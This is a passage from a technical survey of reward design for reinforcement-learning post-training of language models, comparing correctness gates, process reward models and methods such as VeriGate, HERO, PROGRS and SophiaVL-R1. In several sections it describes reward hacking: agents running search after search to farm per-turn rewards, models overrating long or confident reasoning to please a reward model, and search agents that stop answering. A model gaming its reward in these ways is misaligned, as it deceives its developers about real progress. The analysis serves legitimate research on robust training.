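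$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

With binary correctness rewards, GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which multiplies a problem's weight by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of sampled answers that are correct. This factor is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at both p = 0.05 and p = 0.95. Dr.GRPO gives every problem the same weight.

A correctness gate shifts learning toward easy problems. At a success rate of p = 0.05, about 66% of groups of eight are all wrong, and at p = 0.95 the same share are all correct. An outcome reward gives no signal in either case. The gated reward gives a signal in the all-correct groups, unless their process scores are tied, but still gives none in the all-wrong ones. If half the training problems are at each success rate, the easy problems' share of the groups that give a signal rises from 50% to about 75%.

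The process score therefore has the most influence on problems the model already solves reliably, and none on problems it never solves. This conclusion comes from the formulas, not from an experiment. It implies that the process score's influence should grow during training as more problems become easy. A developer who watches only the spread of rewards could miss this growth, because all-correct groups no longer have a spread of zero.

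### Correct answers with negative advantages

As the comparison of floors showed, a gate can make a correct answer's advantage negative in mixed groups. For example, rewards of 0, 0.6, 1 and 1 give advantages of about −1.59, −0.12, 0.86 and 0.86. The second answer is correct, and an outcome reward alone would have given it an advantage of about 0.58.

The same thing happens with length penalties. In an example from *DRPO* (2025), such a penalty lowers a correct but long answer's advantage from 1 to −0.17. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a composite reward can make a correct answer's advantage negative. The proof assumes that correctness and the auxiliary rewards are independent, and it doesn't show how often correct answers' advantages turn negative.

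A length penalty is most likely to give correct answers a negative advantage on easy problems. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) gives the example of a group with 15 correct answers out of 16, where a negative advantage may be unavoidable for a correct answer of above-average length because the advantages sum to zero. The paper therefore uses a weaker condition, choosing the penalty so that a response with the highest reward and average length keeps a non-negative advantage.

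*SmartThinker* (2026) protects every correct answer by adjusting the weight in each group. Its length reward is 0 for wrong answers and 0 or negative for correct ones, and the weight must satisfy

$$\lambda \le \frac{p^{\text{err}}}{\mathrm{mean}(r^{\text{len}}) - \min(r^{\text{len}})}$$

where p^err is the share of wrong answers. In the group of four above, we can treat the reward of 0.6 as a penalty of −1 with a weight of 0.4. The limit is then 0.25 / (−0.25 + 1) = 1/3, so the penalised answer would have to earn at least 0.67. When no answer is wrong, the limit is zero and the only safe penalty is none. Full protection for correct answers thus means giving up the auxiliary signal on the easiest problems.

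### A smooth gate

Many tasks have answers that are partly right. Question-answering systems often score these with F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference and runs from 0 to 1. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book about training on one or a few GPUs, uses F1 both as the outcome reward and to open the gate:

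$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,A, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A is the total of the auxiliary rewards and penalties. The table shows how far the gate opens and the reward an answer receives for two values of A.

| F1 | Gate, F1·σ(F1) | Reward if A = 1 | Reward if A = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.152 | 0.021 |
| 0.3 | 0.172 | 0.472 | 0.042 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.033 |
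| 1 | 0.731 | 1.731 | −0.097 |

Verma argues that a hard gate makes updates unstable because the reward jumps at the boundary, whereas a smooth gate can be differentiated. This reason is weak because GRPO never differentiates the reward. A better reason for a smooth gate is that partly correct answers get different rewards, so a group with no fully correct answer can still produce a signal, which restores some learning on hard problems. However, a smooth gate also rewards some wrong answers. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the model answers "Pierre Curie", F1 is 0.5 and the gate is at 0.311.

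Verma adopted the gate after simply summing the reward terms had failed. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, using LoRA, which adjusts a small add-on instead of all the weights. The reward added F1 and a score for basing the answer on retrieved passages, then subtracted penalties for tool calls, repeated queries and malformed calls. By about step 1,000, the training score had reached 0.50, but average exact-match accuracy had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. After Verma doubled the maximum response length, training collapsed again at step 1,416.

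Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped with the gate in place, but the evidence is thin. Elsewhere in the book, Verma attributes the same fall in accuracy to the F1 reward, and in a later comparison the ungated version survived training but did worse than the gated one. The best gated version also used Clip-Cov, a separate method for keeping the model's outputs varied. It averaged 30.8% in one test with 500 questions per dataset and 23.1% in another, and Verma does not resolve the conflict. The lower figure is below the ungated agent's score at step 500, though the tests may not be comparable. Verma estimates that confirming a difference of 5 percentage points would take about 16 training runs per version, but the reported results seem to come from single runs. They are one practitioner's experience, and nobody appears to have replicated them.

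### Penalties inside the gate

Most of Verma's auxiliary terms are penalties, which, unlike gated bonuses, can make a perfect answer earn less than a completely wrong one. If A is −1.5, a perfect answer earns −0.097 and a completely wrong one earns 0. An answer with an F1 of 0.3 earns more than either.

GRPO makes this worse. Suppose one of eight attempts finds the right answer after many repeated searches and gets a reward of −0.097, while the other seven are wrong and get 0. The correct attempt then has an advantage of −√7, or about −2.65, so training discourages the only success as strongly as it can in a group of that size. The seven failures may have repeated as many searches, but the gate cancels their penalties.

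The penalty weights determine whether this can happen. A perfect answer falls below zero when A is less than −1/0.731 ≈ −1.37. Capping the total penalty at −1 would keep it at 0.27 or higher.

Another option is to apply some penalties to wrong answers as well. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) describes search agents that gradually stopped answering when F1 was their only reward, because giving no answer and giving a wrong one both earned 0. Subtracting 0.1 from any attempt without a search and 0.1 from any attempt without an answer stabilised training. A gate that closes at F1 = 0 would have removed these penalties from every attempt that scored 0, including all those without an answer. Outside the gate, even a penalty of 0.1 can dominate the learning signal in an all-wrong group after normalisation, which helps in this case. However, the agent can avoid both penalties with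 any search and any answer, so they discourage it from not answering but don't teach it to search well.

### Gated Reward Accumulation

The problem is harder for software agents, because they take many turns and rarely succeed. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained agents to fix bugs in code repositories. Their method, Gated Reward Accumulation, ignores lower-priority rewards until a higher-priority one reaches its threshold.

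| Reward | Value | Counts only if |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | −2 without a submission, −1 for an empty patch, 0 for a patch that fails the tests, 10 for one that passes | always counts |
| Correct format, each turn | 0.1 | the agent submitted a non-empty patch |
| Tool call runs without error, each turn | 0.1 | the patch is non-empty and the format is correct |
| Choice of tool, each turn | 0.2 for the shell, editor or submit tool, 0.1 for web search | the patch is non-empty and the format is correct |

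This isn't a correctness gate, because a patch that fails the tests still opens it. (The paper's general formula would close the gate at an outcome reward of exactly 0, but its description of the method and its experiments keep it open.)

A turn can earn up to 0.4, and an agent has at most 15 turns. If the rewards were simply added, an agent that used every turn and never submitted could earn 15 × 0.4 − 2 = 4, while one that submitted a failing patch after five turns could earn 2. The gate lowers the first total to −2 and leaves the second unchanged. An agent could still gain by padding its run with extra turns, since a failing patch submitted after 15 turns could earn 6, but a working patch always earns more than 10.

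Sun and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to imitate about 3,000 attempts by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, and then ran up to 100 steps of GRPO on 457 tasks. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, averaged over three random seeds.

| | Submitted | Submitted a change | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Plain sum, step 100 | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
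| Gated, step 75 | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| Gated, step 100 | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

When the process and outcome rewards were simply added together, the total reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent ran one search command after another until it reached the turn limit. The gate prevented this, and the result is more trustworthy than most in this field because it used three seeds. On 50 tasks about crashes in the Linux kernel, the gated agent's submission rate rose from 22% to 86% by step 75.

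The agent didn't get better at fixing software, though. It solved 0.2% of the issues both before and after. Empty submissions (the first column minus the second) rose from 28.0% of attempts to 71.4% by step 75. An empty patch keeps the gate shut, so these attempts earned nothing for their format or tool use. They probably increased because submitting an empty patch scores −1, while failing to submit scores −2. The gate removed the reward for stalling, and the agent then seems to have learned from the outcome reward mainly to submit.

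Sun and colleagues also varied the threshold for counting step rewards. When the step rewards always counted, the rates of submissions and changes had both fallen to zero after 75 steps. When they counted only if the issue was solved, which almost never happened, both rates still improved, but more slowly than when they counted for any submission. Step rewards therefore seem to help somewhat if the gate opens often enough.

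### When the gate stays shut

The strictest threshold still allowed some learning because its outcome reward distinguished between kinds of failure. An outcome reward of only 0 or 1 treats all failures the same. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how the lack of signal can get worse in agents, because rare rewards give uninformative updates, which lead to poor attempts, which make rewards even rarer.

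Verma ran an ungated model for 156 steps on a task it could never do, and the reward stayed at exactly zero. However, a model can still learn when most steps have zero reward. When Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, about 70% of the steps had zero reward, and Verma nearly stopped the run. The average reward on the remaining steps was 0.48, and the model was learning steadily. Verma recommends logging the shares of all-wrong and all-right groups separately to distinguish these cases. Under a gate, the same log would show how often the process score alone decides the advantages.

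One remedy is supervised warm-up, in which the model imitates successful attempts before reinforcement learning begins. This helps only if the model learns enough from imitation to open the gate being used. After warm-up, Sun and colleagues' agent changed the code and submitted it in 19.6% of attempts, which was enough for their gate. It solved only 0.2% of issues, so a strict correctness gate would have stayed shut in almost every attempt.

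Partial credit opens the gate earlier, as F1 does in Verma's formula. The credit has to track real progress, or the model can earn it without getting closer to the answer. For agents that fill in web forms, Verma suggests checking that the fields contain the right values instead of rewarding clicks. Verma would always count rewards for valid tool calls and penalties for loops, but would put rewards for efficiency behind a gate that is gradual at first and becomes strict once the agent sometimes succeeds. These suggestions are design advice rather than experimental results.

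Starting with easier problems has the most direct experimental support. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a graph-search task on which the original model never produced a correct answer. Methods with denser rewards, incentives for varied answers and finer credit assignment all failed. Adding easier examples to the training set eventually let the model solve the hard task, with no change to the algorithm. The result comes from one artificial task, and the researchers had to write their own versions of several of the failed methods, so it doesn't rule out denser rewards in general.

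Easier problems also have a drawback under a correctness gate. Once the model solves them reliably, they produce all-correct groups in which the process score is the only signal. A developer who adds easier problems to open the gate might therefore want to remove them when the model no longer gets them wrong.

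## Using the process score only to separate responses with equal outcomes

A correctness gate discards the process score when every answer is wrong. Other methods rank responses by the verifier's outcome reward and use the process score only to break ties, so wrong answers also get some process credit.

### VeriGate's switch

VeriGate, which Agrawal and colleagues published in May 2026, uses PRM scores only when every response in the group is wrong. In a mixed group, it is identical to GRPO. If all responses are correct, the model learns nothing from the group, because Agrawal and colleagues regard such prompts as already solved.

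When all responses are wrong, the PRM scores their steps. Each step then gets the sum of its own score and all later ones:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

Here r_{i,k} is the score for step k of response i, which has S_i steps. The idea is that a useful step leads to other good steps, so the continuation is extra evidence of its value. VeriGate then normalises these sums over all the steps in the group:

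$$A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)}$$

Every token in step j gets the advantage A_{i,j}. Suppose one wrong response has step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another has 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Summing the scores from each step to the last gives 1.9, 1.0 and 0.1 for the first response and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the second. The first response's steps get advantages of 1.97, 0.59 and −0.79, and the second's get −0.33, −0.64 and −0.79. Training therefore reinforces the first response's two sound steps and discourages its faulty third step, which a single reward per response can't do.

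### What the accuracy gains amount to

After one epoch of ordinary GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model received no reward on 39.9% of MATH prompts. To test VeriGate, Agrawal and colleagues trained this model for 900 steps and the 7-billion-parameter version for 800, using eight responses per prompt and a 7-billion-parameter PRM. The table shows the smaller model's average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the individual scores.

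| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 24.8% |
| Dr.GRPO, outcome reward only | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, no outcome reward | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, in all-wrong groups only | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without the gate (PRM only) | 21.7% |
| VeriGate without the sums over later steps | 25.3% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The paper reports average relative gains over GRPO of about 20% on the smaller model and 12% on the larger one. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6. About 70% of the smaller model's gain comes from one benchmark, AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. The larger model's biggest relative gain was 50% on AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 6.67% to 10%, or one more correct answer on a 30-problem test.

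The ablations suggest that the gate matters more than how VeriGate credits individual steps. Adding the gate to the product of step scores raised accuracy from 10.0% to 26.7%, only about a point below the full method. Dr.GRPO, which doesn't use a PRM, came almost as close to the full method and did better than VeriGate on MATH-500. Each setting seems to have had one training run, so differences this small could be noise.

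Another ablation added λ times the outcome reward to every step score in every group. Raising λ from 0 to 1 didn't help consistently. This is a poor test of a weighted sum, because it repeats the outcome reward at each step. If the researchers still added the scores of later steps to each step's own score, the first step of a correct ten-step answer would receive the outcome reward ten times, compared with three times for a correct three-step answer.

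### Is VeriGate hard to hack?

To measure reward hacking, Agrawal and colleagues compared VeriGate with training on the product of step scores. They scored the responses with the training PRM and with a second PRM, Math-Shepherd, which was not used in training.

| | Training PRM | Math-Shepherd | Verifier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.508 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 0.016 |

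The product-trained model scored well only with the PRM it had trained on, which is a typical sign of reward hacking. VeriGate's scores were more even across PRMs, and Agrawal and colleagues take this as evidence of better reasoning. However, both models were correct less than 2% of the time on these hard prompts. The comparison also favours VeriGate, since the other model never received a verifier reward, and it provides little evidence about how VeriGate compares with a weighted sum or a correctness gate.

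The VeriGate paper also claims that VeriGate reduces the share of prompts without any reward faster than GRPO, but the figure cited for this plots PRM scores, according to its caption.

The theoretical case for robustness rests on a short proof. If a trick changes every sum in a group from c to ac + b, with a above 0, then the mean changes to ac̄ + b and the standard deviation to aσ. The advantages stay the same:

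$$\frac{(ac_{i,j} + b) - (a\bar{c} + b)}{a\,\sigma(c)} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)}$$

The proof is correct but covers only tricks that affect every sum in the group in this way. A trick usually appears in only a few responses at first. If two of eight wrong responses contain a phrase that the PRM overrates, their advantages rise and training makes the phrase more common. By the time all eight contain it, the phrase may no longer raise their advantages, but the model has already learned to use it.

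A second gap is that the constant b must be added to the sums, not to the step scores. If a confident tone raises each step's score by 0.1, the sum rises by 1.0 for a step with nine steps after it but by only 0.1 for the last step. The advantages therefore change even if every response uses the same tone.

The sums can also favour longer responses. Suppose a group has two wrong responses, one with two steps and one with six, and every step scores 0.8. The short response's steps get advantages of −0.58 and −1.15, while the long one's get 1.73, 1.15, 0.58, 0, −0.58 and −1.15. Training encourages the first three steps of the long response and discourages all of the short one, although the PRM rated every step the same. It also discourages the final step of both responses, since the last step has the smallest sum in any response with positive scores. *DeepSeekMath*'s version for process rewards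 normalises the step scores before summing them, so it would favour neither response here.

Cheng and colleagues blamed this kind of sum for the collapse that led them to develop PURE. VeriGate limits the danger by using the sum only in groups where every response is wrong, and the smaller model's responses couldn't exceed 512 tokens. Without the gate, the method performed worse than GRPO, but even then it didn't collapse. The protection is still incomplete, because if padding made answers worse, more groups would be all wrong and the training would depend more on the PRM.

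Agrawal and colleagues don't report the length or number of steps of VeriGate's own responses, which would have tested this. They measured both only for the product-trained model, whose highly scored wrong answers were longer and had more steps than its poorly scored ones. Adding a step can't raise a product of scores between 0 and 1, so this PRM seems to overrate long, structured responses. Summing the step scores instead would also reward length directly.

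### Separate scales for right and wrong answers

HERO, the method that Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, introduced, also ranks responses in mixed and all-correct groups. Its scores come from a 7-billion-parameter reward model that rates the whole response, so it has no separate score for each step. Let r be this rating. HERO finds its minimum and maximum separately among the correct and the wrong responses and computes

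$$u = \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min} + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The reward is then

$$R = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the answer is wrong} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta u & \text{if the answer is correct} \end{cases}$$

With α = β = 0.05, the setting for problems that a verifier can check easily, wrong answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and correct ones between 0.95 and 1.05. A group of four might look like this:

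| Answer | Reward model's score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Right | 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Wrong | 7 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| Wrong | 1 | −0.05 | −1.09 |

The third response gets the reward model's highest score but still ranks below both correct answers whenever α + β is below 1.

When every answer in a group is wrong, the narrow range doesn't limit the score's influence, because GRPO's normalisation cancels α just as it cancels a process-reward weight. Four wrong answers with scores of 1, 2, 4 and 7 get advantages of −1.09, −0.65, 0.22 and 1.53 at any α. The answer that scored 7 gets a larger advantage than either correct answer in the table. HERO can therefore amplify noise in such a group, just as a correctness gate can when every answer is correct.

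HERO also weights each prompt by how much the reward model's scores vary:

$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(\sigma_u - \bar{\sigma})}}$$

σ_u is the standard deviation of the scores for this prompt, and σ̄ is its running average. Tao and colleagues call this a difficulty weight, with limits of 0.5 and 2 in their main description and 0.4 and 3 in the appendix. A large spread can mean that a problem is hard but also that the reward model is erratic.

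Their formula multiplies every reward in the group by w, so normalisation in standard GRPO would cancel the weight completely. Yet they report that the weight raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on easily checked problems and from 69.4% to 73.2% on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers are hard to check. Either their code applied the weight after normalisation or these differences are noise.

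### HERO's results

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 epochs on 2,000 problems, with eight responses per prompt. They used three sets of problems, chosen by whether a verifier could check the answers. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and on two others whose answers a GPT model judged.

| Training problems | Test problems | Verifier only | Reward model only | HERO |
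|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 58.3% | 56.4% | 62.0% |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 57.1% | 54.6% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 47.4% | 55.1% | 56.8% |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 54.2% | 53.7% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 56.1% | 55.1% | 58.8% |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 58.9% | 54.0% | 64.1% |

HERO also had the highest average in all six comparisons on OctoThinker-8B, a weaker model, beating the better alternative by 2.0 to 5.6 points. This consistency is encouraging, but each model seems to have been trained only once, and the eight seeds that Tao and colleagues mention are for testing.

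A plain weighted sum of the verifier and the reward model did worse than HERO. With the best of three weights, it reached 58.7% on easily checked problems and 61.4% on HardVerify-Math, compared with HERO's 62.0% and 73.2%. Training on the reward model alone could fail badly. On hard-to-check problems, the average reward-model score rose from below 5 to above 40 in 150 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to nearly zero. The main results still list 79.6% for this setting, so that figure presumably comes from a checkpoint before the collapse.

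Other methods still put correctness first but rank responses differently. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) sorts them by correctness, then by rough length, then by a reward model's preference. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) has a judge rank only the correct responses, so wrong answers never receive process credit, and shifts the scores of the correct ones to average zero. For coding agents, *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has a judge compare pairs of attempts with the same verifier result and limits the size of the resulting bonus. In preliminary experiments, neither ranking all such attempts at once nor grading them by a rubric clearly helped.

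### Centering the scores of wrong answers

PROGRS, the method of Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, uses the process score in every group but treats it differently for right and wrong answers. It subtracts the average process score of the group's wrong answers from each wrong answer's score and leaves the correct ones unchanged. The advantage is

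$$A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \tilde{S}_i$$

where S̃_i is the process score after this adjustment. In one example, a model maximises an expression by assuming that all its variables are equal. The solution is wrong but tidy, and it scores 0.736. The group's wrong answers average 0.643, so the bonus is only 0.093.

The process score comes from a PRM, with a penalty for erratic step scores. The method divides the steps into blocks of three and computes each block's mean μ and standard deviation σ. The block then earns

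$$0.4\,\mu + 0.6\,\mu\,e^{-2\sigma/\mu}$$

and the process score is the average over blocks. Three steps that each score 0.7 earn 0.7, while steps scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have the same mean but earn only 0.47. Because the blocks are averaged, extra steps don't automatically add reward.

PROGRS also avoids amplifying noise, because it doesn't divide the process score by its standard deviation. If seven wrong answers score 0.50 and an eighth scores 0.52, the eighth gets an advantage of 0.0175λ instead of √7.

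When λ is below 2, a correct answer always has a higher advantage than a wrong one, because their outcome advantages differ by at least 2 and the process scores lie between 0 and 1. A wrong answer can still have a positive advantage. For example, with one correct answer in a group of eight, each wrong answer has an outcome advantage of −0.38, so at λ = 1 a centered process score of 0.4 raises its total advantage above zero.

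Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that centering reduces noise without changing the expected update. This would be true if they subtracted the same constant from every response, but they subtract it only from wrong ones. Let ∇ log π(y) be the direction of change that makes response y more likely. Its average over wrong responses, counting correct ones as zero, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(y\ \text{is wrong})\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = \nabla P(\text{wrong})$$

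which generally isn't zero. Without centering, the positive scores of wrong answers push the model toward being wrong. Centering removes that push, which is a better reason for using it than noise reduction.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest problems in MATH. The baseline is DAPO with only an outcome reward. The last column shows the average across all six benchmarks.

| Method (responses per prompt) | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | Average |
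|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (8) | 48.8% | 68.4% | 30.7% |
| Outcome only (16) | 52.0% | 69.7% | 31.5% |
| PROGRS without centering (8) | 54.0% | 67.8% | 32.2% |
| PROGRS (8) | 59.0% | 74.9% | 35.6% |

Removing the centering lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 7.1 points, to slightly below outcome-only training. With four responses per prompt, centering the scores of all responses together gave 63.8% on MATH-500, compared with 74.1% for PROGRS, which centers only the scores of incorrect responses. PROGRS scored lower than centering all responses on AIME 2024 (10.7% against 13.3%) and marginally lower on AMC 2023, although the paper claims it scored higher on every benchmark.

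Each figure averages ten runs, though the paper doesn't make clear whether these were separate training runs or repeated tests. The text also omits the number of training steps. On a 7-billion-parameter model, PROGRS had the best scores on MATH-500, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, but it scored 57.0% on AMC 2023, compared with 66.0% for an outcome-only model. No one seems to have independently replicated PROGRS, HERO or VeriGate.

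### Should wrong answers earn process credit?

An ablation of HERO comes closest to a direct test. Tao and colleagues used graded scores only for wrong answers in one version and, it appears, only for correct answers in another. The second version resembles a correctness gate with a high floor. Grading only the wrong answers gave 61.4% on easily checked problems and 68.4% on HardVerify-Math, compared with 59.4% and 62.2% for grading only the correct ones.

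Some of this gain may come from the reward model giving some credit to correct answers that the verifier rejected. On HardVerify-Math, two versions of the verifier recognised only 68.4% and 38.6% of correct answers. However, the ablation used training problems that the verifier could check, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

VeriGate provides further support. Agrawal and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model only on the 2,969 MATH prompts that still earned no reward after an epoch of GRPO. Average accuracy was 14.9% with the outcome reward alone and 24.7% with VeriGate. The paper doesn't give the untrained model's scores, so part of the gap may exist because outcome-only training lowered accuracy.

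However, ranking every correct answer above every wrong one isn't enough to prevent a collapse. Li and colleagues' runs with a low weight on brevity ranked answers this way and still collapsed, because brevity broke ties in groups where every answer was wrong. Tu and colleagues also got better results when wrong proofs received no reward, although they tested on only 46 problems.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a higher-scoring wrong answer is closer to a correct one. Brevity is almost no guide to this. A good PRM should be a better one, but VeriGate uses its PRM only on prompts where every answer is wrong, and Agrawal and colleagues' plots show that its scores match correctness less well on harder problems. Tao and colleagues found that their reward model usually ranked correct answers above wrong ones, but in 13.7% of mixed groups it did little better than chance.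 Neither study measured how well the scores rank wrong answers against each other.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that partial credit can help or hurt training even when the scores are accurate. In its experiments, responses must satisfy two constraints. Giving 0.5 for each constraint sometimes led the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct responses taught it both. In other cases, partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

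The share of all-wrong groups may also overstate the need for partial credit. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 156 prompts over five training runs with groups of eight, and every prompt produced at least one useful group. Lack of signal wasn't the only obstacle, since 35 of the prompts improved slowly despite having at least as many useful updates as the average learnable prompt.

One variant in *ScalePRM* (2025) sets a step's advantage to zero when it conflicts with the step's quality. A sound step in a failed solution therefore isn't penalised, but a group in which every response is wrong still produces no training signal.

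*SCOPE-RL* gives partial credit only for progress that a rule can check. When fewer than half of eight responses are correct, the model tries the problem again with a series of m sub-questions in the prompt. It earns

$$R = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Pi_i + \frac{1}{2}\,\Pi_m C$$

where Π_i is 1 if the first i sub-answers are all correct, and C is 1 if the final answer is correct. With three sub-questions, getting the first two right and the third wrong earns 1/3. Getting the first one wrong earns nothing, even if the final answer is right. This rule therefore lets a wrong final answer outrank a right one, which HERO and VeriGate never allow.

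A second stage returns to the original problems and applies a judge's process score only to correct answers, because scoring wrong answers could reward short or fluent mistakes. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on 2,400 problems from each of two collections. Average accuracy was 55.8% and 53.6% with outcome-only GRPO, 65.9% and 62.4% after the first stage, and 66.4% and 64.8% after the second. Most of the improvement came from the first stage, which gives wrong answers partial credit. But the sub-questions in that stage also guide the model through the problem, and these results don't separate the effects of guidance and partial credit.

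## Weighting the process reward by its agreement with outcomes

The value of partial credit for wrong answers depends on the quality of the process score, which a developer can test against the verifier. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, a useful process score should usually be higher for the right ones. Some methods use this comparison, or a related test, to determine how much to rely on the process score.

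### Lowering the weight when wrong answers score higher

In *SophiaVL-R1*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. A second model, with 3 billion parameters, gives the reasoning in each response a single process score from 0 to 1, whether or not the final answer is right. To train this scorer, they collected 470,331 responses from a GRPO run, had a 72-billion-parameter model grade them, and kept a balanced set of 156,703.

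Let μ_c be the average process score of a group's correct responses and μ_w that of its wrong ones. The trust weight γ is

$$\gamma = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mu_c \ge \mu_w \\ e^{\mu_c - \mu_w} & \text{if } \mu_c < \mu_w \end{cases}$$

and each response earns

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + 0.3\,\gamma\, e^{-s/T} R_{\text{process}}$$

where s is the current training step and T is the total number of steps, here 1,500. The table works through two groups of four at the start of training. The second group has the same process scores as the first, but the wrong answers have the high ones.

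| | Trusted group | Distrusted group |
|---|---|---|
| Process scores of the right answers | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.2 |
| Process scores of the wrong answers | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.7 |
| Trust weight γ | 1 | e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 |
| Rewards of the right answers | 1.27, 1.21 | 1.07, 1.04 |
| Rewards of the wrong answers | 0.12, 0.06 | 0.16, 0.13 |

The trust weight changes the learning signal very little. In the distrusted group, the right answers have advantages of 1.04 and 0.96, compared with 1.07 and 0.93 if γ were fixed at 1. The outcome reward already dominates any mixed group when the process score can add at most 0.3.

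Process scores lie between 0 and 1, so the trust weight γ also can't fall below e^(−1) ≈ 0.37, even if every wrong answer scores 1 and every right answer scores 0. In one of the paper's examples, a word problem about splitting a restaurant bill, a response with an arithmetic error got a process score of 0.7, higher than the score of one correct response. The trust weight for that group was 0.74.

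If a group's answers are all right or all wrong, one of the two averages doesn't exist and the formula gives no value for the trust weight γ. Any positive value would have the same effect, because GRPO's normalisation cancels it along with the 0.3 and the decay term. The trust weight therefore doesn't protect the groups where the process score has the most influence.

The decay term lowers the weight on the process score from 0.3 at the start to 0.18 halfway through and 0.11 at the end. Fan and colleagues reason that the process score is most useful early on, when sound reasoning often still leads to a wrong answer. Their schedule never removes the process reward entirely, unlike the one in the video-editing study.

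### How much the trust weight adds

Fan and colleagues trained versions without some of these parts. The table below shows average scores out of 100 across six benchmarks, along with separate scores for two of those benchmarks.

| Version | MathVista | MMBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 67.5 | 83.3 | 67.4 |
| Outcome reward only | 69.9 | 83.4 | 68.2 |
| Process reward added, no trust weight or decay | 67.4 | 82.6 | 67.4 |
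| Process reward with decay | 70.2 | 83.7 | 69.1 |
| Process reward with trust weight and decay | 71.3 | 85.4 | 70.3 |
| The same, with an untrained scorer | 68.4 | 84.0 | 68.5 |

Simply adding the process reward to the outcome reward eliminated the gain from outcome-only training. Decay then raised the average by 1.7 points, and the trust weight raised it by another 1.2. No version used the trust weight without decay, so its separate effect is unknown. With an untrained scorer, the full method did about as well as the outcome reward alone, which suggests that the safeguards can prevent most of the harm from a poor score without making it useful.

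The full version also scored best in this comparison on all seven benchmarks, one of which uses a different scale. But there seems to be only one training run per version, and one lucky run could raise all seven scores.

Another experiment in the paper gives an idea of the noise. It replaced the trust weight with an uncertainty-based weight, e^(−v), where v is the variance of three scores given to the same response, so the weight fell when the scores disagreed. Three scores between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 2/9, so this weight stays above 0.8 and the rule is close to having no trust weight. It scored 69.1 on MathVista and 85.1 on MMBench, compared with 70.2 and 83.7 for the version with decay only. If two such similar rules can differ by 1.1 and 1.4 points, the trust weight's gains of 1.1 and 1.7 on the same benchmarks could be mostly chance.

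The exact shape of the decay seems to matter little. A straight-line decline over the same range gave 70.2 and 84.1. Nobody appears to have replicated the study.

### Filtering the responses instead of changing the reward

A developer can also keep the process score out of the reward and use it to choose which responses to train on. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with the Process Consistency Filter (PROF), which samples n responses to a problem, keeps m of them and trains on those with the outcome reward alone.

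The filter works in four steps:

1. The verifier marks each response as correct or wrong, and a PRM scores its steps.
2. Each response gets the average of its step scores, minus a penalty if it has only one step or too many.
3. The filter decides how many correct and wrong responses to keep, making the two numbers as equal as possible.
4. Among the correct responses it keeps those with the highest averages. Among the wrong ones it keeps those with the lowest, or in another variant a random selection.

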